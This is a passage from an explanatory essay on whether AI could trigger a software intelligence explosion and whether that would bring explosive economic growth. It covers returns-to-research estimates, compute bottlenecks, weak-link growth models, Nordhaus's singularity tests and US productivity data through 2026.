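The estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining older kinds of neural network with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training produced a 2,700-fold gain, while changes that help equally at any scale produced only a 2.6-fold gain. With a fixed stock of chips, future discoveries that depend on scale might improve efficiency much less.

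In Tadepalli's figures, the returns ratio (efficiency growth divided by staff growth) depends heavily on how efficiency growth is measured. Staff at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 on a logarithmic scale. One study of the price of running AI models puts efficiency growth at 1.17 on the same scale, which gives a ratio of 1.4. Using only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, about 0.09 a year, gives a ratio of 0.1. The lower ratio is probably too pessimistic, because companies already own enough chips to benefit from many innovations that work only at large scale. Still, careful statistics can't make the ratio precise while efficiency growth is this uncertain.

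The measures of research effort are also poor. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area. A narrow definition of the area leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. Either error biases the ratio if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed. Counting people who published also misses unpublished work inside companies.

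Other gaps could make the true ratio higher. Most estimates cover only the first and largest stage of training and leave out later training and the tools that let a model search the web or run code. Most also measure the cost of training a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using one. Nobody knows whether returns to research are the same for both. Chan and colleagues also point out that a mathematical model that works when the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year may fail when it grows a hundredfold, because some problems have to be solved in order.

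### More researchers or better ones

Jones's equation treats researchers' quality and quantity as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong for people, a million copies of a mediocre AI system may not replace one excellent researcher either.

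Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work a chip can do on tasks that AI has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Suppose AI can do 80 percent of the tasks, and a project needs every task in fixed proportion. All the human researchers can move to the remaining 20 percent, so research becomes at most five times faster, however many AI systems there are. To raise the limit to ten times, AI has to learn half of the remaining tasks. Tadepalli assumes that a laboratory can partly make up for slow tasks by doing more of the others, which raises the limits but does not remove them.

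Improving capability without efficiency also fails, because if AI learns more tasks but the chips can't run more AI systems, the same number of systems must cover more work. A lasting acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to improve quickly enough, and each has its own returns ratio.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency ratio at 1.07 and the capability ratio at 3.45. The capability estimate uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks have the same mix of lengths as METR's test tasks, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

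This probably overstates progress in capability, because length is only one thing that makes a task hard. Choosing which problem to study might take an experienced scientist an hour, yet be automated later than routine programming work that takes a week.

To allow for errors in the inputs, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published ranges. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect disagreement between studies and the model leaves out some obstacles. The more useful result is that the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

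### Experiments limited by computing power

The most serious omission in these models is the computing power needed for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments.

Economists often describe two inputs that need each other with this formula, where L is research labour and C is computing power, both set to 1 at the start:

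research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The closer ρ (rho) is to zero, the more easily labour can make up for a lack of computing power. If ρ is negative and the supply of AI researchers grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and output levels off at 2^(−1/ρ) times its original level. Research can then become at most 32 times as fast if ρ is −0.2, four times as fast if it is −0.5, and twice as fast if it is −1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a limit of about 30 for a ρ of −0.2. It also quotes Epoch AI, which said it knew of no good estimate of how strongly AI research depends on both labour and computing power.

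A critic in the online discussion of Davidson's article doubted the formula because computing power per researcher has changed by several orders of magnitude. If computing power and researchers were such poor substitutes for each other, the critic argued, a shortage of one should already have nearly halted research. Davidson found this convincing against the simple formula, but less so if the scarce input is experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

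The dispute therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be to be useful. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month, each using one hundredth of the computing power of its largest training run. A discovery then makes all training twice as efficient. If experiments as powerful as the old ones still teach researchers what they need, the company can now run 200 a month. But if experiments have to become more powerful along with the largest model, it can still run only 100, even though it has twice as many AI researchers to propose them.

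Whitfill and another economist, Cheryl Wu, tried to settle the matter by studying how laboratories responded to changes in the relative cost of staff and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues read the limited evidence as ruling out a software intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow with the largest models. They may not have to, since researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI systems might learn to do this better. But Gundlach's results suggest that some of the most valuable innovations look unimpressive in small experiments.

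### Feedback that takes time

Jones's equation also assumes that every improvement starts to help research immediately. Ord examines what happens when AI improves in rounds that each take time, and he calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. AI can then improve extremely fast, but its ability cannot become infinite in finite time.

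If each round raises A by A², then A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in four rounds. At six months per round, this takes two years, and A continues to grow faster than any exponential. If the same feedback worked continuously, A would become infinite after six months.

A mathematical singularity requires rounds to shorten fast enough that their total length is finite, as in Chalmers's example, where each takes half as long as the one before. Rounds of 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on also keep getting shorter, but their total length grows without limit. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can approach zero. The largest training runs now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, though companies can improve an existing model with further training in the meantime.

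Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while most of the papers discussed above use it for the returns ratio, λ/β. When λ is 1 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5 and the returns ratio is 2. When β is 2, with λ still at 1, they are 0 and 0.5. Under either definition, r has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate, but the two values are otherwise not comparable.

Ord's result rules out infinite progress, which hardly anyone expects, but still allows progress fast enough to be dangerous. He thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate while rounds get shorter, become a very fast exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

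An acceleration could also end early because AI improves only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two procedures that each account for half the cost of training. If AI makes one of them almost free, training becomes only about twice as efficient, and further work on that procedure achieves almost nothing. A returns ratio above 1 this year would therefore be evidence of acceleration, but not of how long it would last.

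### AI as a researcher in 2026

The equations assume that AI systems can do research, and in 2026 these systems began to do a substantial amount of it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists several recent results in mathematics. The best known is OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, or roughly 100 years of continuous work by a single agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

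The proof is strong evidence that many AI systems can work productively in parallel on a hard problem. It provides less evidence about β or the need for experiments. A computer can check a proof quickly and with little computing power, whereas the only sure test of a new training method for large models is to train a large model.

Results in AI research itself are more mixed. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety, and that an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review for a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than for the main conference. Anthropic compared decisions about how to continue a project made by its model Claude Mythos Preview and by human researchers, and the model's were better 64 percent of the time. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced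 people can complete in hours or days.

The companies describe the effect on their own work in ways that are hard to compare. Anthropic reports that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Google says, less precisely, that AI plays some part in almost all coding, technical design and generation of research ideas, though how much varies by task.

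Even with Anthropic's figure, if people have to do the other 74 percent of the work at their old pace, moving all of them onto it makes research only 1.35 times faster at most. The effect may be larger because AI also helps people with that work. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Such estimates are unreliable. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

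Cunningham and colleagues use the higher figure to test whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Raising the index by one point takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. With a returns ratio of 1, that requires about 15 percent more research effort, so each point has to make research at least 15 percent more productive to supply the extra effort needed for the next.

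The score of Anthropic's best model rose 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. If research became four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9 percent to productivity. Reaching the threshold for self-sustaining feedback would have taken roughly a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself but was getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

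An average over 16 points can hide such a change. If the first ten points together made research only 30 percent more productive, a fourfold overall gain means each of the last six added 21 percent, which is above the threshold. If the true overall gain was only twofold, each of those six added about 7 percent.

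## Would faster AI progress bring faster economic growth?

An intelligence explosion would make AI's abilities improve faster, but economic output need not rise at the same speed. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, was a great advance in AI's abilities but added almost nothing to GDP. Economists disagree widely about how much growth better AI would bring. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade.

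### How slow tasks limit output

Suppose an insurer employs 100 people. Fifty read claims, fifty visit damaged houses, and together they settle 100 claims a day. An AI system then takes over the reading at no cost. If the fifty readers retrain as visitors, the company can settle at most 200 claims a day, however capable the AI is. If they can't retrain, it still settles 100, with half the staff.

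The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy. If AI does for free the tasks that make up half of all costs, and people still need the other tasks in the same proportion, output at most doubles. Economists call a task like the house visits a weak link because it improves slowly and is hard to replace, so it limits total output.

In practice the proportions are rarely fixed. The insurer could ask customers for photographs and make fewer visits. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. When σ is zero, the proportions are fixed. When it is below 1, a task that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending, and when it is above 1, the task takes a larger share. In theory, making a single task free would make output infinite if σ is 1 or more, but if σ is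 below 1, output stays finite as long as any task remains scarce.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford give a formula for the gain from making some tasks free. According to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks. They set σ at 0.3, based on studies of how easily companies replace labour with capital. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent. If AI did half of all the work that people are now paid for, about a third of GDP, output would rise by just under a fifth.

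The formula holds the output of every other task constant, as if the claims readers never retrained for other work. If the freed workers and machines all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ) instead, and the gain would be much larger. The table shows both results when AI does a third of the economy's work at no cost.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if freed resources stay idle | Gain if they move to the remaining tasks |
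|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

A gain of 78 percent spread over 20 years would add about 2.9 percentage points to annual growth, more than doubling the usual American rate. Weak links therefore prevent partial automation from producing infinite output, but they still allow growth well above anything since 1970.

Jones and Tonetti's best evidence for a low elasticity comes from computers. Between the late 1990s and the early 2020s, computing power became much cheaper and more plentiful, yet its share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent, as one would expect if σ is below 1. But those computers did a limited range of tasks, and AI may replace people more readily.

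### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), first circulated in 2015, William Nordhaus tried to decide between stagnation and singularity by looking for early signs in the statistics. The stagnationist ideas he lists include Gordon's worry that the great inventions may be running out. The opposing view is that rapid progress in computing could spread until the whole economy accelerates.

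Which side is right depends largely on how easily information can replace other inputs. Suppose information becomes cheaper every year while other inputs do not. If it can easily replace them, companies use more and more of it, its share of costs rises towards 100 percent, and the economy's growth rate approaches that of computing. If it can't, its share shrinks and the other inputs limit growth.

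Nordhaus worked out how the statistics should look if a singularity were approaching. A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists six of his tests with their results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, now tracks some of them. The last column gives the lab's readings as of 1 July 2026, from *Tracking the economic singularity* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

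| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Reading in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent | Rising, but about 100 years away | Still rising on its old trend |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Falling slowly, except for computers | Not tracked |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | Slowly shrinking | Not tracked |
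| Information makes up most of the capital stock | Rising, but more than 100 years away | Rising; computing equipment's share is back to its level of the early 2000s |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | Not tracked |

He concluded that "the economic singularity is not near". That is a sound reading of the evidence for the years he studied. It is weaker as a forecast, because extending a slow trend for a century assumes that growth will not depart from the trend, as it would in an explosion.

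Some of the tests are also hard to interpret. The Stanford lab leaves out the ratio of capital to output because it could rise or fall. It would rise if companies built huge amounts of capital before it produced much, but fall if each machine later produced far more.

The lab added measures of its own, such as electricity generation and real interest rates, for a total of 12. In July it classed six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. The two are capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in companies' fixed assets. Both had been rising since long before ChatGPT. However, the lab compares recent values with the level of each trend in 2010, so a share that has kept rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

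### Automation and slow-growing sectors

If automation raised growth, one might expect growth to have risen throughout the past two centuries. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a paper first circulated in 2017, start from a model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which machines take over tasks one by one. Long-run growth per person in this model is

g / (1 − α)

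where g is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of tasks that machines do. If g is 1.3 percent and α rises from a third to a half, growth rises from about 2 to 2.6 percent a year, because a richer economy also builds more machines. But American growth stayed close to 2 percent a year while machines took over farming, spinning and much of manufacturing, and capital's share of income was roughly stable for most of the twentieth century.

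Aghion and his co-authors explain this with Baumol's cost disease. The economist William Baumol noticed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones, such as many services, expand. Suppose half of an economy's workers start in factories and half in nursing, and people want the two products in fixed proportions. Factory productivity rises by 10 percent a year and nursing productivity doesn't improve. Output grows by 4.8 percent in the first year, but each year factories need fewer workers, and more move into nursing. Growth falls to 2.6 percent in the eleventh year and 0.5 percent in the thirty-first, and total output never quite doubles.

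Automation can offset this decline by turning slow tasks into fast ones. If machines take over some nursing tasks every year, the fast part of the economy gains new work while its old products shrink as a share of the economy. Aghion and his co-authors show that the two forces can balance, which keeps growth and capital's share of income steady even when machines do nearly everything. That would explain why a series of great inventions left the growth rate unchanged. It also fits the stagnation thesis, since growth would slow whenever companies ran short of new tasks to automate.

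The same reasoning applies to research. If AI designs experiments instantly but people still have to run them, discovery is limited by how fast people can run them. Aghion and his co-authors accept that growth could explode if AI took over all the tasks in both production and research.

### Simulations with weak links

To estimate how much automation had contributed to past growth, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, the country would have lost at least 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

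The gain from automation comes after a machine replaces a worker, because machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The switch itself brings little gain, since the machine then costs about the same as the worker. The 3.6-point figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, the minimum falls to 0.1 points, and most of the case for automation as the main source of past growth disappears.

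They then simulated the future, with automation speeding up research and research speeding up automation. In one scenario, machines improve as fast as they have in business generally. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than with constant growth. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, or 13 percent in the revised simulation in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

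The fast version has the economy growing 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the usual American rate, so actual growth has not matched it so far. The slow version assumes that AI resembles earlier automation, which is the main point in dispute. Both base their returns to research on Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy, which imply a returns ratio of about a third. Most estimates for AI software are several times higher. The simulations therefore show how an economy with weak links responds to faster automation, but they can't show how fast automation would be after an intelligence explosion.

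Whether every task is eventually automated also makes surprisingly little difference to growth over the next few decades. Jones and Tonetti ran the slow version twice, once with every task eventually automated and once with 3 percent of tasks never automated. Growth finally explodes in the first case, while in the second it falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at their own tasks. But the two paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

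### Automation fast enough to remove the weak links

People who expect explosive growth can accept this arithmetic but argue that the weak links won't last. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, automating half of them for free doubles output, but automating 90 percent multiplies it by ten, and 99 percent by a hundred. Once AI has automated one task, companies have a strong reason to use it on the next, because the remaining tasks are the expensive ones.

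Jones and Tonetti's model gives an idea of the speed this requires. While capital's share of income is steady,

growth of output per person ≈ automation rate / (1 − σ) + everything else

where the automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At a rate of 1.7 percent and a σ of 0.3, automation adds 2.4 points to annual growth, and everything else has added roughly nothing. Growth of 15 percent a year would need an automation rate of about 10 percent, six times the historical pace. People's remaining share of tasks would then halve every six or seven years. That is very fast, but the figure does not look impossible for desk work now that AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories. For nursing, wiring and building, it would require robots that are not yet in wide use.

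World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* makes this argument formally. Its main model rules out weak links by assuming an elasticity of exactly 1, but the article also shows that sufficiently fast automation can overcome them. When the feedback is only just strong enough for an explosion, the explosion may take many decades to appear in output. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) likewise reports that, in the model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, growth can become infinite despite such bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

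Automated factories could also produce explosive growth. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. If robots, mines and power stations could together build a copy of themselves in two years, industry would grow by about 41 percent a year, even without better technology. But if any part of this loop still needs people, the supply of workers limits growth. The Stanford lab looks for such a loop by estimating how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. That share would be 100 percent if the loop were fully automated, but in electronics it is flat or slightly falling.

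The blog Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts much of Jones's framework but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest case, mostly because it expects automation to come earlier. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously each group takes weak links.

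### A laboratory's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, presents three scenarios for the American economy to 2030. The scenarios all set σ at 0.5 but differ in how many tasks AI can do, how widely companies use it and how much it saves on each task.

| | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
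|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Comparable forecasts | Daron Acemoglu, OECD | Banks and consultancies in 2023 | Models of general AI taking off |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Workers receive 45 percent of national income, down from 60 percent today, and unemployment among cognitive workers approaches 20 percent. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median expectations were close to the substantial scenario.

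Hardly any of the extra growth comes from faster research. Even in the extreme scenario, it raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they left out some of the feedback between research and automation, so this estimate is probably too low. Growth in this scenario could still reach 15 percent without an intelligence explosion if companies adopted AI for ordinary office work quickly enough.

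Such growth might not last. The scenarios exclude rapid advances in robotics and stop in 2030. If AI did all cognitive work but no physical work, output would rise to a higher level and then its growth would slow again, as in the insurer's case. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will transform the economy. The paper doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, so the extreme one shows what very fast adoption would lead to, without estimating how likely that is.

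### What economists expect, and a bet

Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) describes a survey in which economists and AI experts predicted major progress in AI but growth rates similar to today's. Even when asked to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, they predicted annual GDP growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall to 55 percent.

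The answer of 3.5 percent is worth taking seriously because the respondents accepted a leap in capability and still predicted only a modest change in growth. This implies that they expect weak links to limit growth strongly, adoption to be slow, or both. RAND, an American research organisation, produced a higher estimate. In its simulations, annual growth was an average of 3.8 percentage points higher with AI that could fully replace workers than with AI that only assisted them. The median difference was 2.6 points, below the average because a minority of the simulations produced very fast growth. RAND treats the results as an upper bound because the simulations assume that companies can deploy such AI safely.

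Benjamin Moll, an economist who doubts that growth will explode soon, bet against it in August 2026. Under the terms given in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho lose if American real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. Measuring from the previous peak means that a rebound from a slump doesn't count. Moll staked $40,000 and Ho $200,000, against a total of $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others.

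At these odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if such a year has a 20 percent chance of happening. MacAskill can therefore think explosive growth by 2033 unlikely and still find the bet attractive. But money would be worth less to the winners in a suddenly much richer country, so the chance may need to be somewhat above 20 percent for them to find the bet worthwhile. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would come very close to winning by 2030.

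### Evidence that could separate the two sides

GDP may be a poor way to settle the broader argument, because Moll could win the bet even in a country that AI had transformed. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technology could in principle accelerate by many orders of magnitude with little change in real GDP growth. If AI made medical advice almost free, the advice could shrink to a tiny share of spending and, like cheap computers, hardly affect the total.

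The rate of automation is a more direct test. If machines keep taking over people's remaining tasks at about 1.7 percent a year, the weak-link economists are right for now. A rate near 10 percent for several years, in physical as well as office work, would favour their opponents even before GDP responded much. Measuring the rate will require better evidence than a chatbot's account of history. A task should count as automated only when companies stop paying people to do it, which can be decades after an AI system first succeeds at it. Jones points out that more than 20 years have passed since driverless cars showed what they could do in a desert race.

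The price of work that AI has not automated is also informative, but only over time. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, wages in occupations that AI does not directly affect, such as construction and electrical work, are 34 percent higher by 2030 than they would be without AI, while wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower. Both sides should expect the price of this scarce work to rise at first. If weak links persist, it will stay high and those occupations will take a growing share of spending. If machines later take over the work, its price will fall again while output continues to accelerate.

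Spending on AI would help to show how easily it replaces other inputs. If the price of a given amount of AI work falls while AI's share of national income keeps rising, the elasticity of substitution may be above 1, unlike that of computers. A few years of heavy spending on data centres would not show this, because companies may be building ahead of demand. The relevant measure is the share of national income that customers spend on AI services after the building boom has passed.

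None of these signs could be decisive yet. In Anthropic's scenarios, almost all of the difference between modest and extreme change appears after 2027, so an ordinary-looking economy in 2026 would be consistent with either.

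## Productivity since 2022 and how each side has responded

American labour productivity has grown faster in the 2020s than it did in the 2010s. In a release dated 8 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports growth of 2.3 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019. An hour of work now produces about 5 percent more than it would have at the earlier rate. Brynjolfsson thinks AI has begun to contribute. Several other economists who have looked for AI's effect in the same figures think most of the acceleration has other causes.

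The new rate is slightly above the 2.2 percent average since 1947 and well below Gordon's 2.82 percent for 1920–70. Manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.3 percent a year, so factories contributed almost nothing. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.4 percent, while hourly pay and benefits rose only 0.7 percent after inflation. Workers' share of output was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Cowen and Thiel first based their case for stagnation on people's incomes, and by that measure the recovery is much weaker.

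### Why single quarters mislead

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 alone at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the highest in six years. Output per hour rose about 1.2 percent in those three months, which would compound to 4.9 percent over a year. Converting to an annual rate also multiplies any error by about four. The bureau had first estimated 3.6 percent, and raised it mainly because newer data put output about 0.3 percent higher. Growth over four quarters is steadier, and was revised only from 2.1 percent in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent.

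Annual productivity figures can also be misleading. In 2020 many restaurant and hotel workers lost their jobs. Output per hour is low in those businesses, so the job losses raised the national average even if the remaining workers were no more productive, and the average fell back when those workers returned. In his August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson treats the pandemic jump and the later fall as mostly spurious, and puts growth since mid-2022 at about 2.2 percent a year. The average since 2019 covers both the jump and the fall, so the pandemic distorts it less than it distorts any single year's figure.

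The count of hours worked may also be wrong. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* explains that many employers include unauthorised immigrants when they report their total staff to the bureau, but leave them out of unemployment-insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. Statisticians later use those records to revise the staff figures. If the number of workers missing from the records rose, hours grew faster than recorded and productivity grew more slowly, and if it fell, the opposite happened.

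### Adjusting for effort and idle machines

Output per hour can rise just because business is good. A waiter who serves twelve tables an hour instead of ten because the restaurant is fuller produces 20 percent more without any new method or equipment. The San Francisco Fed tries to remove such effects from its total factor productivity (TFP) series by adjusting for utilisation, which is how intensively companies use their workers and machines. The table gives annual rates in percent, as the bank published them on 10 August 2026.

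| | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| TFP | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Change in utilisation | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| TFP adjusted for utilisation | 2.4 | 0.3 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −0.4 |

By this measure, American businesses worked their existing staff and machines harder over the year, and underlying efficiency fell slightly. Technology rarely gets worse, so two quarters of decline at about 2 percent a year probably reflect errors in the estimates. The bank can't observe effort directly and has to infer it from other data.

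Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, found that output per hour in American business grew by 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, one percentage point faster than in 2005–22. Investment and fuller utilisation contributed 1.3 points, nearly twice as much as before. Adjusted TFP contributed 0.7 points, up from 0.5, so it explains only about a fifth of the acceleration. Its growth is still far below the 2 percent a year of 1996–2004. If TFP is a better guide to innovation than output per hour, the stagnation that Gordon described has barely eased.

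The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a regime-switching model to estimate whether the economy is in a long spell of fast or slow growth. It reports a 57 percent probability that the economy was in a fast spell at the end of 2025 based on labour productivity, and 21 percent based on TFP.

The same gap appeared early in the internet boom. Labour productivity began to pull ahead of TFP in about mid-1996, when companies were buying computers. When the bank's economists ran the model using only data up to 1997, both probabilities of fast growth were rising and the one based on labour productivity was higher, but neither was conclusive. A fast spell had in fact begun, so a low TFP reading today is compatible with a boom. But this is a single precedent, and companies can also invest heavily in equipment that turns out to be worth little.

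Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, rejects the comparison with the 1990s in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He points out that output growth rose then from its usual 3 percent a year to about 5 percent. In the 2020s output has grown at about the same pace as before the pandemic, and productivity has risen because companies have added fewer hours of work. He thinks this looks more like the recovery after 2009. The two periods do differ, but slow growth in hours doesn't have to mean weak demand for workers. Hours also grow slowly when many people retire and few immigrants arrive, even if technology is improving fast.

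### Brynjolfsson's case for AI

In September 2023, Brynjolfsson predicted that AI would roughly double the rate of productivity growth over the next decade (Colvin 2023). The article's headline, *A top economist who studies AI says it will double productivity*, refers instead to doubling productivity itself, which would take growth of about 7 percent a year over that period.

Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the productivity gains had become visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma 2026) reports his estimate that US productivity rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. The government had just cut its count of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP still seemed to be growing quickly. Brynjolfsson concluded that the US was leaving the investment phase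 of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase".

His figures support a weaker conclusion. The revision removed 403,000 jobs, about a quarter of one percent of American employment, so it raised productivity growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point. He also relied on a running estimate that GDP was growing at 3.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025, but the San Francisco Fed later put growth in business output for that quarter at 2.2 percent. Productivity grew no faster in 2025 than in 2024. In March 2025, Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* gave the Labor Department's figure for 2024, which was also 2.7 percent.

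Brynjolfsson himself wrote that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm, so he has a commercial interest in whether AI raises productivity.

His better evidence comes from individual workplaces. In his study of customer-service agents, access to a language model raised productivity by as much as 34 percent. Real gains like these can be hard to find in national figures. If a fifth of all workers use AI for a fifth of their hours and do that work 30 percent faster, output per hour across the economy rises by about 1.2 percent. Spread over three years, that is 0.4 percentage points a year, not much more than the latest revision added to the annual growth rate.

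### Timing and industries

Productivity growth picked up some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which makes it hard to give AI most of the credit. Syverson notes that AI investment was then still very small relative to the economy. Another possible cause, he suggests, is that Americans started more businesses and changed jobs more often during the pandemic, which can move workers to companies that use them better. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board also found that the pickup mostly came before generative AI. They found that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, with most companies using it lightly or not at all, but they expect large and lasting effects later.

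In the February 2026 newsletter *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, McAfee (2026) reports that Daniel Rock, who helped develop the J-curve theory, thinks that the statistics are probably showing the benefits of the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is too young to have affected them. This would fit the timing of the faster growth, but it would also mean that the growth is not yet evidence about generative AI, which most people now mean by AI.

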